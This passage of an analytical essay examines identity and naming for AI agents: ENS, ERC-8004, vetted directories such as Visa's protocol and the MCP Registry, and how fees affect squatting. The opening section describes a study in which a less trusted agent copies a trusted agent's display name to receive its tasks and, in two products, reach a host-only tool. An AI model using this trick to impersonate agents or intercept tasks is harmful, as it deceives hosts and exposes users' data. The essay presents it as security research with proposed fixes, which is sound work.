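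Kumar gave a trusted agent, A, and a less trusted agent, B, the same display name, then recorded which one received a request sent under that name and meant for A. In six of the seven products, the host selected B.

Mozilla's Any-Agent turns each agent's display name into a function that the host can call. When agent B registered under the same name as agent A, B's function replaced A's, and the request reached only B. Google's Python toolkit kept both agents, logged a warning and used the first match. An attacker therefore needs to register first with some products and last with others. In the seventh product, Solace Agent Mesh, both agents shared one message route, and the message system's settings determine which of them receives the task.

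Without breaking any encryption or stealing a key, B would receive whatever the task contained, such as documents or parts of a conversation, and could send back a false answer. In most tests the damage stopped there, and Kumar found no case in which A's login credentials or tools passed to B. In two products, however, B's answer reached a later step where a model could use a tool reserved for the host. A scripted stand-in for the model used that tool, so the test shows that the route exists but not how often a real model would take it.

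The attack works only if B is already connected to the same host as A, or if the attacker has taken over an agent that is. With Google's toolkits, Kumar set the duplicate names by hand and did not show that a low-privilege outsider could introduce one. Six out of seven is not an estimate of how common the flaw is, because Kumar kept only products that failed to reject duplicates. Seven other code paths that Kumar examined avoided the problem. For example, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel refuses duplicates, and the Agno framework routes tasks by an identifier that its operator controls. But A2A's own sample code had the flaw in at least six places, and a search found the same line of code in 83 public repositories, some of them copies of the samples.

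Kumar proposes that the host record an identifier when it admits an agent, tie that identifier to the agent's address or key, and use it to route every task. The display name then appears on screens but has no effect on routing. This is close to a petname list. An identifier that the agent asserts for itself would not be enough, because B could copy it.

The study is strong evidence against letting software act on a display name. It doesn't favor keys over domain names, because a host that routed by full domain would also have kept A and B apart.

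### Recording the first claim

Wilcox-O'Hearn had invited readers to prove the triangle wrong, and said they would have to start by specifying who owns a name. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers hold in identical copies. Those computers agree on the order of the entries, so everyone can see who claimed a name first. This makes a simple rule possible, that whoever claims a name first owns it.

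Namecoin, an offshoot of Bitcoin with names ending in .bit, was the first system to do this. The first valid claim on the ledger gets the name, and the holder keeps it by renewing it. If Norfield holds norfield.bit, every computer in the network rejects a second claim. The name is memorable, only Norfield's key can change where it leads, and no company can reassign it. Its supporters therefore say that Namecoin has all three properties, which seems fair, though security now depends on nobody gaining control of most of the network.

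The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) applies the same idea with smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run identically for everyone. A registrar contract sells names ending in .eth. A registry contract records who holds each name, and a resolver contract stores the data the name points to, such as a payment address. Software that looks up norfield.eth finds its resolver in the registry, then reads the data from that resolver.

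Suppose Norfield's agent tries to register norfield.eth with a single transaction that specifies the name and pays the fee. Ethereum transactions wait in public view before the network records them, so a bot could copy the request with its own address as the owner and pay more to have its copy recorded first, which is called front-running.

ENS prevents it with a procedure in two steps, described in ENS's *ETH Registrar*. The agent first draws a random secret and computes

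C = H(name, owner's address, duration, secret, other settings),

where H is a hash function. It publishes only C, which reveals nothing about the name. It then waits at least 60 seconds. In the second transaction, which has to follow within 24 hours, it reveals the name, the address and the secret, and pays. The contract recomputes the hash and registers the name if C is on record and old enough.

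A bot that sees the second transaction can't register the name without a commitment that is at least 60 seconds old, and by the time it has one, the name should belong to Norfield. Copying Norfield's commitment C doesn't help, because the hash already contains Norfield's address as the owner. ENS warns users that the first step does not reserve the name, so somebody who committed to it independently can still finish sooner. The procedure protects Norfield from a bot that copies its request, but not from a speculator who hears that Norfield is about to launch an agent, guesses the name and registers norfield-agent.eth the day before.

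ENS charges $5 a year for a name of five or more characters, and its documentation for the planned ENSv2 upgrade lists a fee of $8. No step involves an identity document or a person. According to a guide to the code on Mintlify, the contracts that sell names can add new names and extend existing ones, but cannot shorten a registration or change its owner. The claim that no registrar can take norfield.eth away rests on these limits.

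### ERC-8004's three registers

ENS can name anything with a blockchain address, while ERC-8004 is specifically for agents. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) gave each agent a number, a domain name and a blockchain address, and left users to check that the domain belonged to the agent. The version that launched on Ethereum in January 2026 has no domain field and gives each agent a number and a link to a file.

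The identity register issues the numbers. Norfield's agent sends the contract a link to its registration file, and the contract gives it the next free number. The full identifier combines the network, the address of the contract and the number, so two agents cannot share one. The number is also a token that Norfield can sell or transfer, in the same format that digital collectibles use. An agent's payment address starts out as its owner's. The owner can change it only with a signature from the new address, and a transfer clears it, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

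The registration file contains a display name, a description, a picture and the addresses where the agent accepts work. Ethereum's text of the standard does not require the display name to be unique, so a hundred agents could call themselves "Norfield Invoicing". People could tell them apart only by their numbers, which nobody will remember.

After a job, a customer can post a score for Norfield's agent in the reputation register, with tags for what the score measures, such as uptime. The contract rejects scores from the agent's owner and operators. A customer can withdraw a score, but the entry stays visible, marked as withdrawn, and anybody can attach a reply. According to the standard itself, one person can use many addresses to inflate a reputation, and Xiong and colleagues found that this costs only cents per entry.

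The validation register is meant for stronger evidence. Norfield's agent would ask an independent validator to check a piece of work and record a verdict. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or rely on a cryptographic proof or secure hardware. By mid-May 2026, nobody had put this register into use on the three networks Xiong and colleagues studied. The standard also states that its cryptography cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

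People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the proposal, according to a developer guide from the blockchain company Alchemy (Singh, 2026), so it is not a fringe project, even if it began outside the domain industry.

### One agent in both systems

An agent can have a readable ENS name and an ERC-8004 number, but customers need to know that the two belong together. ENSIP-25, a draft specification by premm.eth, raffy.eth and colleagues (2025), who sign with their ENS names, defines a check. Its official test case is a real registration, which Docs.rs' *ensip25 0.4.2* uses in its sample code:

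| | ENS | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ens-registration-agent.ses.eth | Agent 26433 in the identity register on Ethereum |
| Who picked it | The holder of ses.eth, who co-wrote the specification | Nobody: the contract issues numbers in order |
| What it leads to | Records in a resolver contract | A registration file |
| How it confirms the link | A text record whose label includes the register's address and 26433 | The registration file lists the ENS name |

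To check agent 26433, a client reads the ENS name claimed in the agent's registration file. It then builds a text record label from the register's address and the agent's number, and looks for that record under the name. The link is valid if the record exists and is not empty. ENS (2026) stresses that a claim from only one side must fail. An impostor can write norfield.eth in its own registration file, but it cannot add a record to Norfield's name. DNSid also prevents this kind of impersonation.

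A companion proposal, *ENSIP-26, ENS Native AI Identity*, works in the other direction. Without using a directory, a client would start from a name such as agent.uniswap.eth, read a description of the agent there, choose a protocol that both sides support and connect. Tools already automate much of this. *Turning ENS Names into Discoverable AI Agents* describes one that takes a name its user holds, obtains an ERC-8004 number and records the link between the two.

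### Objections and replies

If an employee forgets Norfield's registrar password, the registrar can check some documents and reset it, but nobody can reset a private key. A thief who copies the key can transfer norfield.eth and the agent's number, along with its good reviews, and the contracts will treat the transfer as valid.

Advocates reply that Norfield should not keep everything under one key. It can hold the name in an account that needs signatures from, say, three of five people. ERC-8004 also lets an owner delegate routine updates to a separate operator. Delegation matters more for AI agents than for people, because an agent that holds the owner's key could be tricked into signing the name away. These precautions are sensible and bring back trusted people, but Norfield gets to choose them.

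If Norfield lost the key to an ENS name, it could register the name again after the registration expired. After a 90-day grace period, ENS offers an expired name to anyone at a price that starts near $100 million and falls to the normal fee over 21 days. But ENS lets anybody renew any name. A thief would renew a stolen name, and a rival could pay $5 a year to keep a lost one frozen with its old records. An ERC-8004 number never expires, so if Norfield lost the key to one, it would have to start again with a new number and no track record.

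The first person to claim a name may also not be its rightful owner. The registrar contract cannot distinguish a paper wholesaler from a speculator, and Xia and colleagues found thousands of squatted ENS names. In 2019, before opening short names to the public, ENS let holders of existing domains apply for the matching .eth names, and its staff reviewed each application. Few applied, and many famous brand names then sold for high prices at auction. The process needed human reviewers and still did not protect brands whose owners weren't paying attention.

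Supporters can fairly reply that .com is also first come, first served. In a later dispute, though, an arbitration panel can order a registrar to transfer norfield-payments.example, but there is no registrar it can order to transfer norfield-payments.eth. ENS offers a partial solution by letting the holder of a domain with a supported ending use that domain in ENS after proving control of it with DNSSEC. Norfield would then keep its established name but depend on its registrar again.

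Readable labels still mislead on a blockchain. In the $50,000 case, the impostor could register norfield-payments.eth, obtain an ERC-8004 number and link the two in both directions. Every check would pass because the same person controls both. ERC-8004 also relies on domains for web addresses. According to documentation from Pinata, a file-hosting company, an operator shows that an agent controls a domain by placing a file on it. The impostor could do this at norfield-payments.example too.

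The best reply is that these systems let a customer confirm that it is dealing with whoever held the key last time, even if it never learns the holder's legal name. That may be all a buyer needs from an agent that sells weather data at a cent per request, but a customer paying a $50,000 invoice also needs someone to have already connected the key to Norfield.

The claim that nobody is in charge is also too strong. The owner of ENS's registrar contract can add or remove the contracts that sell names. ENS's governing body, a group of token holders, was due to finish voting on the ENSv2 upgrade on October 25. EconoTimes' *ENS DAO Weighs .eth Upgrade That Would Halt New Registrations* (2026) reported that the upgrade would pause new registrations for a few hours and leave existing names usable and renewable. That is milder than Verisign's first plan for .name, but a group is still making a decision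 about everyone's names.

Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0* calls ERC-8004's identity contract IdentityRegistryUpgradeable, which suggests that someone can replace its code, though it is unclear who. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a participant objected that a single shared register would force every agent to find and identify others in the same way.

Code can also fail without anyone misusing it. ENS launched in March 2017, went offline soon afterwards because of two severe bugs, and relaunched that May. A bare key-based identifier avoids the contracts and the voters, but Norfield would have to deliver it safely to every customer itself.

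## The case for vetted directories run by platforms and payment networks

If Norfield's customers already relied on one intermediary that had checked Norfield, it would not have to deliver its key to every customer. A payment network or a large platform can be that intermediary. It decides which agents to admit, lists their keys, and lets anyone who encounters an agent look it up.

The argument for vetted directories is mostly about incentives. An ANS registration authority admits anyone who controls a domain, and the ENS contract admits anyone who pays. Neither loses money when an impostor gets in. A company that has to cover fraud, or that loses business because of it, has a reason to check applicants more carefully. It can also bind its members by contract, with penalties, and remove an impostor within minutes, without waiting for a registrar or an arbitration panel. Card networks already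 have some of the checking done, because Norfield's bank confirmed that Norfield was a real business before letting it take cards.

Merchants have their own reason to want a vetted directory of agents. In *From bot to buyer* (2025), Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, writes that merchants have spent decades tuning fraud systems to catch behavior that doesn't look human. An honest shopping agent therefore triggers the same fraud alerts as a thief's bot.

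### A payment network: Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Suppose a print shop's purchasing agent wants to buy $900 of paper by card from Norfield's online store. Norfield is now the relying party and has to decide whether the visitor is a real buyer.

Visa has already approved the agent and put it on a registry. The print shop sets limits on what the agent may buy and confirms them with a passkey, a key stored on a phone or computer. When the agent reaches the store, it signs its web request, much as an agent does under Groundmark. Norfield's software rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. The signature must also match an agent on the registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. A company that handles Norfield's web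 traffic, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, can run these checks for Norfield.

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes three signed parts. The first shows that the network approved the agent. The second links the agent to a customer, so Norfield can recognize a returning buyer. The third covers a hash of the payment details, so nobody can swap them unnoticed. If the agent tries to spend more than the print shop allowed, the protocol rejects the purchase before the bank authorizes it.

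Visa (2026) announced on July 2 that agents were buying from independent merchants in Europe, with more than 30 card issuers taking part. It named four merchants but did not say how many purchases agents had made. The head of lastminute.com, one of the four, called it "early days". Mastercard has a similar program called Agent Pay. As of April, though, FBT Gibbons found mentions of agents in Visa's public rulebook but none in Mastercard's transaction rules.

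The protocol protects Norfield from false buyers, but the $50,000 invoice came from a false seller. In June, Visa (2026) announced an Agentic Directory of merchants and agents it has verified. A payment agent that paid only listed merchants would refuse norfield-payments.example, unless the impostor had passed Visa's check. However, the accounts department in that case ordered a wire transfer, which runs outside the card network. Visa says it is extending its model to payments between businesses.

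### A web gatekeeper: Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites and keeps a list of bots it considers legitimate. It listed AI agents separately, as "signed agents", until July 1, 2026, when it merged them into the main list, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*.

An operator applies through an online form, and its agent has to pass two tests. First, the agent must identify itself reliably. Under Web Bot Auth, the newest method, it signs each request, as it does under Visa's protocol. Operators can also publish the network addresses their agents use, but that fails if anyone else shares those addresses. Second, the agent must respect each site's published instructions for bots, keep its request rate reasonable and not attack anyone.

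A listing shows that an agent has a good track record. It doesn't establish that the operator is a registered company or that the agent will pay its bills, and a site owner can still block a listed agent.

Cloudflare also labels each agent "direct" if only its operator can use it, or "intermediary" if many people can. The intermediary label matters a great deal for fraud. If a popular shopping assistant has a million users and one is a thief, Norfield receives the same valid signature for the thief as for everyone else. Cloudflare calls this transitive trust and is experimenting with passing on information about the end user. Without that information, an investigator in a case like the WorkOS break-in would learn which service the agent came from but would need the service's records to find the person.

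### A tool directory: the official MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. Norfield could publish one that lets customers' agents look up unpaid invoices. The official registry, whose backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, stores a short description of each server and the location of its code or service.

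Every server name begins with a namespace that the publisher must prove it controls. Norfield's would be its domain with the parts in reverse order, as in example.norfield/invoices. To claim it, Norfield puts a public key in its domain's records or in a file on its website, and its publishing tool signs the current time with the private key. If the signature is valid, Norfield can publish under example.norfield.

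A developer without a domain can log in through GitHub, the code-hosting site, and publish under io.github followed by the account's name. Model Context Protocol now lets only the owners of a GitHub organization publish under its name. Ordinary members used to be allowed to, so any of them could have overwritten a server published under that name.

This is domain validation, with the same limits as under ANS, so the impostor can publish as example.norfield-payments. The registry vets only names. It leaves code scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The project's *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

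### Who pays, and who can remove an agent

| | Visa's protocol | Cloudflare's list | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator vouches for | It approved this agent | The agent identifies itself and has behaved well | The publisher controlled the domain or account |
| Who bears a loss | Cardholder, bank or merchant, depending on the dispute | The bot policy doesn't cover losses | The user: the registry comes with no warranties |
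| Grounds for removal | Not in the introductory guide for merchants | Breach of any requirement, such as traffic that doesn't match the stated purpose | Illegal content, malware, spam, or a server that doesn't work |
| Appeal | Not in that guide | None in the bot policy | A public request on GitHub |

The row on losses complicates the argument from incentives. Visa writes the rules that decide who pays, but banks and merchants usually bear the cost of card fraud, and cardholders may bear the cost of an agent's mistakes. According to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, from the newsletter of the software company TinyFish, Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

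In an example from TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*, an agent books a flight on the right route and under budget, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveler has to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, yet the agent followed its instructions and the merchant did nothing wrong. FBT Gibbons argues that US consumer rules may not help, because the traveler authorized the agent. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the industry has not settled how merchants, card issuers and agent platforms divide losses that don't come from plain fraud.

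Visa still has a reason to vet agents, because it loses something if shops and cardholders come to distrust them. That reason is weaker than it would be for a company that pays every claim. Directory members can also carry the risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms for its tool directory made developers cover any claims against Anthropic arising from their servers.

If a thief uses the print shop's card, the shop can ask its bank to reverse the charge, a remedy the other designs lack. FBT Gibbons contrasts this with x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in digital dollars. Those payments settle instantly, and the payer has no right to a reversal.

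A directory can in principle remove an agent within minutes. If merchants consult Visa's registry at every purchase, an agent that Visa deletes should fail the next check. The MCP Registry is slower. Its maintainers mark a bad server as deleted, but the entry stays readable, and each marketplace that copied it decides whether to drop it. The maintainers expect marketplaces to fetch updates perhaps once an hour. They also say they have little capacity for moderation, so any delay in reading a complaint adds to that hour.

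Norfield's complaint might not be simple, either. The moderation policy's grounds for removal don't mention impersonation, but Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid servers that falsely imply affiliation with someone else, and the launch post invited users to report impostors. An impostor that called its server "Norfield Official" would clearly break the terms, but one that offered "invoice lookup for Norfield customers" might not. The maintainers also won't remove a server just because it does the same job as another.

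### Tying an agent to a legal person

Norfield can't learn from any of the three lists which company is legally responsible for an agent. A directory can provide this information by requiring a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), which is optional in ANS. Regulators promoted LEIs after the 2008 financial crisis, when they struggled to work out which firms owed money to which. Each 20-character code belongs to one legal entity. An issuer checks the application against official business records and publishes the result in a free database, and the company must renew its registration each year.

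An LEI would distinguish Norfield from the plumbing firm with the same name. But LEIs are public, so the impostor can copy Norfield's onto its own agent card. The code helps only if someone trustworthy has tied it to a key that Norfield controls. The foundation that oversees LEIs has a signed version for this purpose, the verifiable LEI. Both versions work only for organizations, which leaves out a student who publishes an agent in their own name.

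"Know your agent" checks are named after the "know your customer" checks that banks run before opening an account. They are meant to establish who built an agent, whom it acts for and what it may do, and then to monitor it. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* quotes Visa's Rubail Birwadker on the need for continuous validation of an agent's behavior. Such validation goes further than a certificate check and might catch a supplier that changes its model after passing an audit, if the change shows in the agent's behavior. The checks have no common definition yet. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported in September that Visa and Mastercard were working on a shared protocol with Ant International, a payments company.

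In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a broader system, in which each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier linked to information that others could look up before dealing with it. The uses they listed are close to those in the Singapore Consensus, but users could also check for safety certifications. They thought the case was strongest where a system makes financial transactions or contacts people. They didn't expect everyone to adopt IDs voluntarily, so they looked at how the parties that deal with AI systems could encourage adoption. A payment network is well placed to do that, because it can refuse agents that have no ID.

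Public bodies have moved more cautiously. The Singapore Consensus recommends identifiers but doesn't assign anyone to issue them, and NIST's concept paper starts with agents inside companies. For now, then, the lists that a stranger's agent is likely to encounter are private.

### Gatekeepers and the agents they leave out

Whoever runs a vetted directory can also keep rivals off it. FBT Gibbons expects that antitrust law will eventually have to address whether the companies that control payment infrastructure are using market power. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, written before the July merger, calls Cloudflare's program both quality control for its paying customers and gatekeeping for everyone else. That description seems to me to fit any list that one company runs for a large part of the web.

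The best reply is that the list is advisory, since each site owner can overrule it. Cloudflare has also proposed an open format that would let others curate their own lists, according to Plushcap's *Beyond IP lists*.

Small developers have had a harder time getting listed. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, which a student's new agent would not reach. The July 2026 rules list no such minimum. The MCP Registry is the most open of the three, because a free GitHub account is enough to get listed.

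Open directories, however, list many unverified servers. In April, the security company UpGuard (2026) compared four directories of MCP servers. GitHub's listed 57 servers, all from established providers. MCP.so listed more than 17,000, with vague criteria for its "official" label. At Smithery, a marketplace between the two in size, only 8% of a sample of 847 servers carried the badge for verified vendors. UpGuard also searched for 43 brand names. For every official server, it found 3 to 15 unverified ones using the same brand.

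Many of those are probably harmless, since hobbyists like to build tools for products they use. UpGuard, which sells brand monitoring, counted names, not attacks. Still, a customer's agent that searched for "Norfield" in the larger directories could easily be choosing among listings from strangers, some with "official" in their names.

The domain companies warn that private silos create lock-in. If Norfield's agent builds up a good record with Visa, it can't take that record to Mastercard. Visa replies that its protocol builds on open web standards, and it describes its newer service, Intelligent Commerce Connect, as working with any network or protocol (Visa, 2026). This makes it cheaper for a merchant to accept agents from several schemes. But only Visa can add an agent to its registry, even though anyone can implement the protocol.

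Separate lists will also conflict. Cloudflare might drop an agent for ignoring sites' instructions to bots while Visa still approves it for payments, and both decisions could be correct under each company's rules. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, propose a thin index called NANDA. An agent could register directly, or a company could keep its agents in its own store and have the index redirect inquiries there. They accept that the index would then hold poorer information about the agents that companies control most tightly. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, also criticize disconnected registries and propose linking an agent's identities across them.

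Such a map would show a customer that the "Norfield Invoicing" in one directory is the agent that another directory removed last week. The customer would still need a rule for which directory to believe. A cautious payment agent could refuse any agent that either directory had removed, which would stop more impostors, but a mistaken removal by either one would also block payments to Norfield.

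## Does charging for names keep squatters out?

Unlike a payment network, which can reject applicants, an open register admits anyone who meets its technical rules. Its operator therefore needs another way to discourage someone from registering ten thousand names. The usual proposal is a fee, because the operator can charge one without judging who deserves a name.

### Names that cost nothing

Friedman and Resnick (2001) explain in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* why free names cause trouble. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs each round, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see the past record of play under each name.

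If people have to keep their names, cooperation lasts, because anyone who cheats gets cheated in the next round. If a new name is free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by dropping the old name and coming back as a newcomer with a clean record.

Other players protect themselves by treating every newcomer badly for a while. An eBay seller, for example, might ship at once to an established buyer but wait for a newcomer's check to clear. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better. Dues reduce the group's potential gains by a share α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave and are replaced each round. If a tenth leave each round, the loss is about 5%, and honest newcomers bear most of it. A customer who refuses to pay any supplier whose first log entry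 is less than 90 days old is imposing dues on new suppliers.

An entry fee can replace the dues. Players can trust newcomers immediately, because a cheat has to pay again for every new name. But the fee has to exceed what the cheat gains, and in a register for agents those gains differ enormously from person to person.

### When squatting pays

Suppose a squatter registers N names at a fee of f each. Each name has a chance p of leading to a sale or a successful fraud, which is worth v. The expected profit is

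N × (p × v − f).

The scheme pays whenever p × v is more than f. The number of names only multiplies the result. Here are three schemes with 1,000 names each and invented but plausible chances:

| Scheme | Value of a success | Chance per name | Profit if names are free | Profit at $10 a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on misspelled names | $2 | Certain | $2,000 | −$8,000 |
| Guessing names that companies may want to buy | $20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $4,000 | −$6,000 |
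| Look-alike names for invoice fraud | $50,000 | 1 in 200 | $250,000 | $240,000 |

A $10 fee makes the first two schemes unprofitable but barely reduces the profit from the third, the invoice fraud. Making that unprofitable would take a fee above $250 a name, which a student with one agent would also have to pay. Different chances would change the break-even fees, but a fee always removes the schemes that earn least per name first.

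### Five free days

The first row of the table describes a real business. In the 2000s, a registrar could return a new .com name within five days for a refund. This helped customers who had misspelled a name and let registrars cancel fraudulent orders, but it also allowed "domain tasting". Tasters registered names in bulk, many of them misspelled brands, put advertisements on them and counted the visitors. They kept the names that looked profitable and returned the rest in time for a refund. By June 2008, registrars were returning 17.7 million names a month.

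The .org registry acted first, in June 2007, when it began charging 5 cents for each returned name, but only to registrars that returned more than 90% of their registrations. Returns fell from 2.4 million in May to 152,700 in June, according to Gasster's *Final Report on Domain Tasting* (2008). A representative of the registry said that two companies had done most of the tasting there and that both had stopped.

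ICANN then imposed charges in two steps. Each registrar kept a free allowance of 50 returns a month or 10% of its net new registrations, whichever was greater. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the results:

| Month | Charge per return above the allowance | Names returned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | None | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | 58,218 |

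A registrar that registered 1,000 names and returned 300 had 700 net registrations and an allowance of 70. For the 230 returns above that allowance, it would have paid nothing in June 2008, $46 in July, and $1,552.50 under the final rule.

Returns fell 84% within a month of ICANN's first charge, which was 20 cents. This compares returns over time with no control group, so something else may have contributed. But the .org fee and ICANN's first charge came a year apart, and returns dropped sharply right after each. The .mobi registry adopted the higher charge a month late, and its returns rose from 587 in July 2008 to 5,007 in April 2009, probably because some tasters had moved to where tasting was still cheap.

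However, the figures count returned names, and a taster could still pay for a misspelled brand and keep it. Gasster reports that ICANN's non-commercial users think fees are likely to deter only infringers who run many sites.

Later evidence on paid domains fits that view. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined what attracts attackers to particular registrars and domain endings. It compared more than 29,000 domains, half of them malicious, on 73 features, according to ICANN (2025), which funded the work. Each dollar off the registration price was associated with 6.6% more malicious domains, and each dollar of promotional discount with 49% more, as Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* reports. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, applies the 49% figure to registration fees in general, which greatly overstates the effect of price.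 These are correlations, and registrars that run promotions may also check their customers less.

Attackers also buy names in large numbers at ordinary prices. Customers registered nearly 85 million new names under generic endings in 2025. Aaron, Strutt and Rose report in *Malicious Actors Accounted for as much as 20% of New Domain Name* that 8.5 million of these, about 10%, were on blocklists by mid-May 2026, and they project that the true share is closer to 20%. A critic on an ICANN mailing list, who signs as karl (2026), objects that a blocklist entry is hearsay and doesn't prove malice. This is a fair objection to the method, but even if half the entries were mistakes, abusers would still have paid for more than four million names in a year.

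### Namecoin

Namecoin, the blockchain that sells names ending in .bit, charged 50 namecoins to claim a name when it launched in 2011. The fee then halved about every two months until it rounded to zero. The developers wanted to prevent an early rush for the best names and make names cheap afterwards. Once the fee was gone, a claimant had to lock up 0.01 namecoin in the name and pay about 0.005 for each transaction.

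In *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design* (2015), Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues found that squatters held at least 76% of Namecoin's .bit names. Owners can hold each name at a different address, which makes it hard to see who has many. But Namecoin had no built-in way to list a name for sale, so squatters put their contact details in the names' records, usually the same details in all of them. The researchers therefore counted a name as squatted if its record appeared more than about ten times. Bonneau, a co-author of the study, wrote in a 2015 mailing list message, *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle*, that four major squatters held more than 100,000 names.

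The researchers also visited the sites. Of about 120,000 .bit names, 9,354 had records meant to lead somewhere, and 5,374 of those returned a web page. Three squatters owned 4,629 of the pages. Removing duplicates, error pages and nearly blank pages left 222 sites with real content, and only 28 of those were not also available at an ordinary domain. The 28 are the sites that gave anyone a reason to use .bit, though people sometimes miscite the figure as the number of names that nobody had squatted.

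Squatting on this scale does not seem to have made much money. Kalodner and colleagues estimate that squatters sold at most about 250 names to ordinary users in Namecoin's history. But registration was cheap enough that a squatter could hold thousands of names on the chance that .bit would become popular. Newcomers found every one-character and two-character name taken, along with most names matching the world's most visited websites.

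Kalodner and colleagues conclude that Namecoin's fees were far too low to deter squatters. But a new user also had to download the whole ledger, open an account at a currency exchange and wait about three days before buying a name. Few honest users did this, so squatters would have held a large share of the names at almost any fee.

The value of the names mattered too. OneName, a service for online profiles that used the same ledger and paid its users' fees, had about 20,000 distinct, properly formed entries, while there were only about 1,000 comparable .bit domains. The researchers think this is mainly because profile names are worth less than domain names, since people reach a profile through a link or a search and don't have to remember its name.

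### What a yearly rent did to ENS

ENS has charged for names in several ways, so its history gives a better test. From May 2017 it sold .eth names by sealed-bid auction. The winner paid a deposit, which was refundable after a year if they gave up the name. About 93% of the names went for 0.01 ether, roughly $4 at the August 2020 exchange rate, so squatters typically had to deposit only a few dollars per name. In November 2018 alone, four addresses registered large numbers of names, many of them dates, numbers and Chinese words in Latin letters.

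In May 2019 ENS replaced the deposit with a yearly rent of $5 for most names. Short names are scarcer, so it charged $160 for four-character names and $640 for three-character names. Names from the auctions would expire in May 2020 unless somebody renewed them, with a grace period until August.

Xia and colleagues collected the records up to late August 2020 and looked for squatters in two ways. They counted well-known names as squatted if one address had held names belonging to different companies, such as google.eth and redbull.eth. They also generated misspellings of 100,000 popular domains and checked which ones somebody had registered. The two tests found 33,662 names. They then marked every other name those holders had ever owned as suspicious, bringing the total to 279,193.

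Only 67,614 of the suspicious names were still active at the end. This looks like a success for the rent until one works out what happened to everyone else:

| Names ending in .eth | Ever registered | Still active in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Held at some time by a suspected squatter | 279,193 | 67,614 (24%) |
| All others | 94,048 | 22,962 (24%) |
| Exact matches with well-known names | 15,179 | About 43% |
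| Misspellings of popular domains | 18,483 | About 52% |

The first two rows come from the study's totals, and the last two are subsets of the first. Suspected squatters and other holders gave up names at the same rate because of the rent, so squatters' share of the names stayed at about 75%. The suspected squatters gave up their speculative names and kept many of the brand names and misspellings, as the profit formula predicts at $5 a year.

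The test for suspicious names is crude because it marks every name held by anyone who ever held two famous names. The data also end only weeks after the first mass expiry, and prices and holders have changed since. Still, I don't see how these numbers could be evidence that a small yearly rent selects for honest holders.

A high price did not show that the buyer was the rightful holder either. When ENS auctioned short names in 2019, amazon.eth sold for 100 ether, google.eth for 52.9 and apple.eth for 51. The auction records don't show whether the companies bought them. Xia and colleagues suspect that some of the buyers were squatters.

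The premium that ENS adds to expired names was much smaller in 2020. It started at $2,000 and fell to zero over 28 days, and buyers had paid it on 389 names by the end of the study. The falling price stops bots from competing on speed for a released name, because whoever values the name most buys it first. That buyer may be a criminal, since Kalodner and colleagues point out that a phisher could value a bank's name more than the bank does. They know of no pricing rule that prevents this.

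### Agent registers in 2026

The registers for agents have mostly started out free or nearly free. Lowe's *The AI Agent Attack Surface Is Growing Faster Than It Can Be Monitored*, which draws on scans by the brand-protection company ZeroFox, reports about 174,000 agents in GoDaddy's ANS register. The count had grown from about 95,000 to 150,000 over three weeks in June. Two shared hosts held about 99.5% of the 174,000. The larger, with 163,500, appears to be a free address that GoDaddy provides, where each agent gets a long random host name and its operator does not need to buy a domain.

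Some of these agents posed as well-known organizations. One claimed to do customer support for the payment service Zelle, although its display name was an iCloud email address. Lowe also found agents using the names of the IRS, the Social Security Administration, the US Postal Service, Citibank and U.S. Bank. Several had appeared within the previous 24 hours. Lowe estimates that setting up such an agent costs close to nothing.

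Lowe doesn't say how many fakes there were, so the scan shows that impersonation happens but not how common it is. The concentration on two hosts isn't evidence of squatting, because a hosting company that creates a support agent for each of its small-business customers would produce the same pattern. ZeroFox also benefits if companies worry about fake agents. Free hosting is still a reasonable concern, since M3AAWG reports that free services such as web hosting were associated with 88% more phishing in the INFERMAL study. The owner of the shared host could at least remove every fake on it without going to a registrar.

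ERC-8004 has a different problem, because its numbers, which nobody chooses, are not worth squatting. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by May 13, 2026, and most were empty shells:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
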